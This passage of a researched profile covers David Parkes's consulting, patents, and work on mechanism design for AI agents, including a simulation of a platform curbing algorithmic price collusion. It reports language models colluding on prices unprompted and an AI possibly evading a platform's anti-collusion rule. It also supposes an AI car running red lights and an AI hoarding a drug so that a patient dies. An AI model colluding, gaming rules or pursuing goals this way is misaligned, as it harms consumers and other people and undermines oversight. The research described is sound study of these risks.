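They said in 2022 that the results were not ready for use as real policy. A later study used the same approach to weigh Covid deaths against unemployment, and *Social Environment Design* (2024) proposed a more general framework for designing policy with AI.

### Start-ups, patents and testimony

Parkes lists 15 outside ties under "expert consulting" in his resume, with dates but no fees, hours or shareholdings.

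| Role | Ended before 2023 | Ended in 2023 | Current, or no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder or co-founder | InfoEdo (2010–12) | Yeast (from 2011), Nift Networks (from 2014) | EconCS, LLC (2019) |
| Adviser | CombineNet (2001–10), TopProspect (2011), Nanigans (2011–17), Curoverse (2012–18), Cogitai (2016–19) | Cmorq (from 2018), Provable Labs (from 2018) | None |
| Consultant | Salesforce AI Research (2019–20) | Chainlink (from 2020) | Keystone Strategy (from 2014) |
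| Expert witness | None | None | Various cases (from 2005) |

His work for Nift, Cmorq and Provable Labs ended in September 2023, the month before he became dean. He doesn't give a reason. He may have wanted to avoid conflicts with his new duties, or he may have been short of time, since he also gave up a journal editorship that month. His newer outside roles are academic, such as the seat he has held since 2026 on an advisory board at the University of Cologne.

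EconCS, LLC shares its name with his Harvard group, but the resume gives only the year he founded the company. In May 2026, the online profile of him at Keystone, a consulting firm, still listed him as co-director of the Data Science Initiative and omitted that he was dean, so it isn't a reliable source on his current work there. As an expert witness, he has written reports and testified at trial on the digital economy, AI and data science. He names no cases or clients.

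The patents show more clearly what a researcher can gain from such work. Parkes lists 16, not counting a duplicate entry, and shares eight of them with Tuomas Sandholm, CombineNet's founder. These eight date from 2009 to 2014 and deal mostly with practical problems in package auctions. One covers ways to detect and relax rules that can't all be met, a problem that a theorist who never saw a real auction might not think of. For example, a buyer might insist on using at most two suppliers and on giving neither more than 40 percent of the order, which would leave a fifth of it unassigned.

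One of his other patents, with two IBM researchers, is on payment discounts in exchanges. The three published a paper on the subject the year after his internship. Another patent, with three computer scientists including Michael Rabin, covers auctions that keep bids secret but let bidders check the result.

### Harvard's rules on outside work

Paid work can also lead a researcher to avoid a question that would embarrass a client, or to delay publishing a result that would help a client's competitor. Parkes's group was publishing on blockchains while he consulted for Chainlink. Readers of such papers would want to know about an overlap like that, although it isn't a conflict in itself and may well have improved the research. A dean also has to keep his consulting separate from the school's decisions, because a company he advises might want to license the school's research or hire its staff.

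Harvard University's *Statement on Outside Activities of Holders of Academic Appointments* (2000) accepts that outside work can "bring fresh insights into Harvard classrooms", but expects full-time academics to put their duties to Harvard first. The Harvard Gazette distinguishes conflicts over personal finances from "conflicts of commitment", in which outside work interferes with a professor's obligations to students and colleagues. It adds that full-time academics need their dean's approval to teach or hold research posts at other academic organisations; for SEAS professors, that dean is now Parkes.

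Faculty can usually spend no more than one day a week on outside work. Harvard Medical School applies this limit to all outside activities combined, and also says that full-time Harvard faculty may not hold executive positions in a business. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences had a similar 20 percent policy in 1999, but people at the university disagreed about what the figure meant (The Harvard Crimson, 1999). Its guidance is looser and allows consulting if the time is not "excessive" and the arrangement doesn't stop anyone publishing research done at Harvard. A year at DeepMind would not fit into one day a week, which is one reason to take it as a sabbatical.

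Harvard also requires its faculty to report private consulting and seats on advisory boards, paid or unpaid, when they relate to their work for the university, according to Harvard University's *OAIR What to Include 2025* (2025). Faculty must also report management roles held by close family. By that standard, Parkes would have to report his work for Keystone and probably his testimony. None of these sources documents a conflict of interest in his case, but without knowing his fees, hours and clients, an outsider can't rule one out.

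## What Parkes says about AI and economics

Parkes set out his main idea about AI and economics in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, a July 2015 article in *Science* written with Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. Economists have traditionally assumed that people are rational, meaning that they have consistent preferences and choose the best available way to satisfy them. People often don't behave this way, but Parkes and Wellman argued that AI systems may come closer, since their designers build them to pursue specified goals. If so, economic theory could be more useful for writing rules for how machines deal with one another than it has been for people.

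### Machina economicus

They called this new kind of agent *machina economicus*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Parkes gave an example in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* (2015). Search engines used to charge advertisers whatever they bid for a place on the results page. Advertisers soon used programs to bid just enough to keep their place, and the resulting bidding wars overloaded the search engines' systems. Google charged each advertiser the next-highest bid instead, and the bidding wars died down.

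This is the second-price auction when only one place is for sale, but with several places it isn't quite strategyproof. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks and the next one 80, a click is worth 10 to Ana, and her rivals bid 8 and 3. If she bids 10, she gets the top place at 8 a click and gains 200. If she bids 7, she gets the second place at 3 a click and gains 560. Still, the new rule made constantly adjusting bids less useful, which was Parkes's point.

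In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview published with the article, Parkes connected online advertising to a theorem called the revelation principle. If a set of rules produces some outcome when people act strategically, another set can produce the same outcome while making honesty everyone's best choice. Under the second set, the organiser asks people what they want and then carries out the strategy they would have used. Parkes said that human societies have few institutions like this, but that AI systems may have more. One advantage of AI systems is that they can report thousands of preferences, which people would find tedious.

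He also imagined an AI that helps people buy a house by asking them to compare pairs of houses until it has learned their tastes. His group later tried a similar approach for course schedules using a language model. An AI could also learn by watching what people do, but Parkes warned that people's choices may not match what their preferences should be. For example, an assistant that sees someone reading work email at midnight might infer that they want more of it.

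He also did not think that rational machines would necessarily behave well. A car told to reach the city as fast as possible might weigh the chance of getting caught and run red lights.

### Rewards for a system of AIs

That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded Parkes $200,000 to apply mechanism design to groups of AIs. In his project summary, in the institute's *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures*, he predicts "a massive number of AIs" with many different owners. He wanted to know how to reward each AI so that the whole system behaves well.

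In *AI Researcher David Parkes*, Kumar (2016) used a self-driving car turning left across traffic to illustrate the problem. One system steers, another brakes and others detect obstacles. Each has its own goal, but together they have to make the turn without an accident.

A simpler case is two warehouse robots that share an aisle. One robot can save 10 seconds by cutting across the aisle, but this makes the other wait 30 seconds. If the first robot's reward depends only on its own speed, it will cut across. If the designer also subtracts the delay it causes from its reward, it will go round. Such effects are hard to calculate when there are many robots and each is still learning.

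Parkes told Kumar that he wanted autonomous AIs to act in ways that were "also good for society more broadly". The project's first two publications were instead about how to learn from data without revealing much about any one person. Privacy was part of the plan from the start, but in September 2016 a paper on transferring rewards between AIs was still only planned.

### From agents to societies

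Parkes's interviews as dean are less technical. When he took office in October 2023, he spoke of AI's "power to do good" and "the perils if we don't get it right" in Harvard SEAS's *Q&A with Dean Parkes*. A few weeks later he told The Harvard Crimson that engineers have to "connect with society in the right way" as well as get the science or the engineering right. In January 2025 he told Harvard Magazine that AI would transform research and education as much as it would transform society.

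Parkes does not discuss jobs in any of these interviews. In 2015, however, he told Harvard SEAS that economists and policymakers should be studying how AI will affect the workplace and the wider economy, though he did not forecast those effects.

His concern with how AIs treat one another reappears in a long report from February 2025. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of such systems into three types:

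- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, as when two cars try to avoid a crash and swerve into each other.
- Conflict: agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Fishing fleets that empty a lake are an example.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete, as when rival sellers keep their prices high.

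Parkes is one of the report's 44 authors and one of its 13 advisers, who contributed least. Wellman had a larger part in the report. According to a note on the first page, the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, so not everything in the report can be taken as Parkes's opinion.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves, because better agents can communicate and predict what others will do. But conflict and collusion could get worse, since agents that pursue their own goals more skilfully may do more harm to everyone else. On this view, the rules for how AIs interact matter more as AIs become more like the rational agents of the 2015 article.

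Parkes chose a similar theme for his John McCarthy Award lecture, "From Intelligent Agents to Agent Societies", scheduled for 19 August 2026. McCarthy had asked how to build an intelligent agent, and in the abstract, published in IJCAI's *Invited Talks* (2026), Parkes asks how to build societies of them. He argues that collective intelligence "does not emerge from capable agents alone" but depends on the mechanisms, incentives and institutions around them. The abstract doesn't mention rationality, which was central to his argument in 2015.

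Other Harvard researchers plan to test whether such societies are worth building. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, they will compare three ways to use the same amount of computing: training a stronger model, letting one model work longer on each problem, and dividing the work among many agents. If a single model performs best, there will be less reason to build teams of AIs, though AIs that belong to different people will still have to deal with one another.

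### How rational are AI agents?

Economic theory is less useful for predicting the behavior of agents that pursue their goals inconsistently, as language models sometimes do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2025), Sara Fish, Parkes's EconCS colleague Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in their instructions affected how much more they charged. Economists can explain why sellers who meet repeatedly might keep prices high, but a rational seller wouldn't change its price because of such phrases.

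Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which it moved right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which it moved left. A third model described road scenes to them. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Each trained model followed the rule it had learned, so the failures came from the conflict between the rules rather than from irrationality. This supports Parkes's claim that capable agents aren't enough. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which was already old, but a better driver would have the same trouble if it couldn't find out which rule the other car was following.

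"We don't claim that AI will ever be perfectly rational," Parkes told Harvard Magazine in 2015, because some problems are too hard for any computer to solve. Researchers had just solved a two-player form of poker, but only after decades of work. He added that AIs may depart from rationality in different ways from people, so *machina economicus* may need economic theories of its own. AIs also lack common sense. In 2011, for example, a price war between programs left an out-of-print biology book on sale at Amazon for $23 million.

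His group has since found a more practical answer in designing rules for how agents actually learn instead of assuming they are rational. Its experiment on collusion takes this approach.

### Teaching a platform to stop collusion

Parkes wrote *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) with Brero, Lepore and Eric Mibuari, the former student who later took an AI safety post. The team simulated an online shop to test whether a platform could learn display rules that keep prices low. Shops like Amazon have a "buy box", which promotes some sellers over others. In the simulation, customers can buy only from the sellers that the platform displays.

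There are two sellers, whose products each cost 1 to supply. In every round, each seller sees the previous prices and picks one of five new ones, from 0.95 to 2.10. Each customer then buys the product that suits them best at its price, or buys nothing. Consumer surplus is what the products are worth to customers beyond what they pay. If the platform displays both sellers and they charge the same price, the paper's formulas give these results per round:

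| Price | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 1.53 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1.81 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The sellers do best if both charge 1.81. But if one drops to 1.53, it earns 0.36 that round while the other earns 0.18. If they met just once, both would therefore charge 1.53. When they meet repeatedly, each can answer a price cut with its own. A seller who cuts its price then gains 0.03 once but loses about 0.08 in each later round of the price war, so a patient seller will keep charging 1.81.

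The sellers' programs don't receive any of this information. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price after each pair of previous prices, and updates it as profits come in. Earlier researchers had found that such programs learn to collude, and that profit margins at German petrol stations rose with the use of pricing algorithms. Brero and colleagues add that such collusion probably doesn't break antitrust law, since the programs never make an agreement.

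The platform sets a price ceiling and hides any seller who charges more, so that seller sells nothing in that round. Brero and colleagues prove that, if the sellers play rationally, a ceiling just above cost gives consumers almost the best possible result. But if costs then rise above the ceiling, nobody can sell at a profit and the market collapses. So they also let the ceiling depend on current prices, and use reinforcement learning to find a good rule for setting it.

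Sellers take time to adapt to a new rule, so its immediate effects can be misleading. The researchers let the sellers learn for 50,000 rounds, during which the platform got no reward. Then they froze the sellers' tables for 30 rounds and rewarded the platform according to consumer surplus. They repeated this about 1,000 times, which took 18 hours on one processor core.

By the end of training, the platform always displayed both sellers, and both charged 1.24, the lowest price at which they made a profit. Consumer surplus came close to its maximum of 0.94. Two rules handwritten by other economists did worse. They display only one seller at a time, so customers can't choose between products, which would limit consumer surplus to 0.77 even at a price of 1.24. A platform that learned alongside the sellers, without waiting for them to adapt, also did worse. The method still worked when the platform,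 like a real one, couldn't see the sellers' tables.

Brero and colleagues then tested the rules on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. To prepare the platform for surprises, they made sellers quote random prices 40 percent of the time in the rounds that counted. The rule that responded to current prices now let sellers charge more when their costs were higher, and it still limited collusion when costs were 1. A fixed ceiling left consumers with zero surplus at the higher costs.

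This is good evidence that a learned rule can stop simple programs from colluding in a small simulated market. It is weaker evidence about real shops, which have many sellers and far more than five prices. Earlier studies had used fifteen prices, but Brero and colleagues didn't have the computing power for that. Their sellers also hadn't finished learning. After 50,000 rounds they were still choosing at random about 60 percent of the time, and the researchers had to switch off the random choices before rewarding the platform. A language model might be harder to control, since it has already been trained on text about collusion and could search for ways around the rule.

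Researchers are still working on the problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) and *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) both cite the experiment.

### Who makes the rules?

Mechanism design normally assumes that someone has authority over the participants. The owner of a shopping website, for example, can hide sellers who charge too much. But many AIs will interact where nobody has this kind of authority. Kumar pointed out in 2016 that the systems in a self-driving car have to cooperate without a manager who makes the final decisions.

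Parkes's answer was to shape the rewards in advance so that the AIs choose well on their own. This could work within one car, because its manufacturer controls every system. It is harder when two cars from different manufacturers meet, since each company would like the other's car to give way. Hammond and colleagues suggest several remedies, including shared norms, secure ways to make agreements, and agents that reward one another for cooperating. Governments could also impose rules, as they do in financial markets.

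Most of this is still a research programme. Kate Larson, another adviser on the 2025 report, wants to use machine learning to find new "institutions", her term for the rules that govern groups of agents. She said in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026) that she was only beginning to think about the problem and had no "concrete results yet". People still design the rules in the AI economy that the Kempner Institute describes.

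Even a platform with the authority to prevent collusion might not use it, because many platforms take a percentage of each sale. In the simulated shop, customers spend 1.47 a round when both sellers charge 1.81, and only 1.21 when both charge 1.24. A platform on commission would earn about a fifth more by allowing the collusion, unless high prices eventually drove its customers away. Brero and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding their platform for consumer surplus, but a real company would have to choose that goal, or a regulator would have to require it.

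### Whose goals count?

Choosing consumer surplus also favours customers over sellers. When the price falls from 1.81 to 1.24, customers gain 0.53 a round and the sellers lose 0.43 between them, so about four fifths of the customers' gain comes out of the sellers' profits. Most people would probably accept this because the high profits came from collusion, but some might not if the sellers were struggling craftsmen and the customers were rich. A platform can learn to pursue either group's interests, and better incentives won't determine which it should choose.

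The same problem arises when everyone has a loyal AI. Hammond and colleagues point out that AIs that faithfully serve their users can still conflict if the users want different things.

Parkes raised this problem himself in 2015, when he told Harvard Magazine, "We'd also have to agree as a society what 'right' means." He asked whether it should mean fair, best for total welfare or within the law. He gave the example of an AI that buys up a drug, hoping to resell it at a profit, and a patient who dies because they need the drug immediately and can't get it. He wondered who would be liable and thought new laws might be necessary.

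He didn't say how society should reach agreement. "Deep mechanism design" proposes letting people vote on the rules, but in an online shop the customers would usually outvote the sellers.
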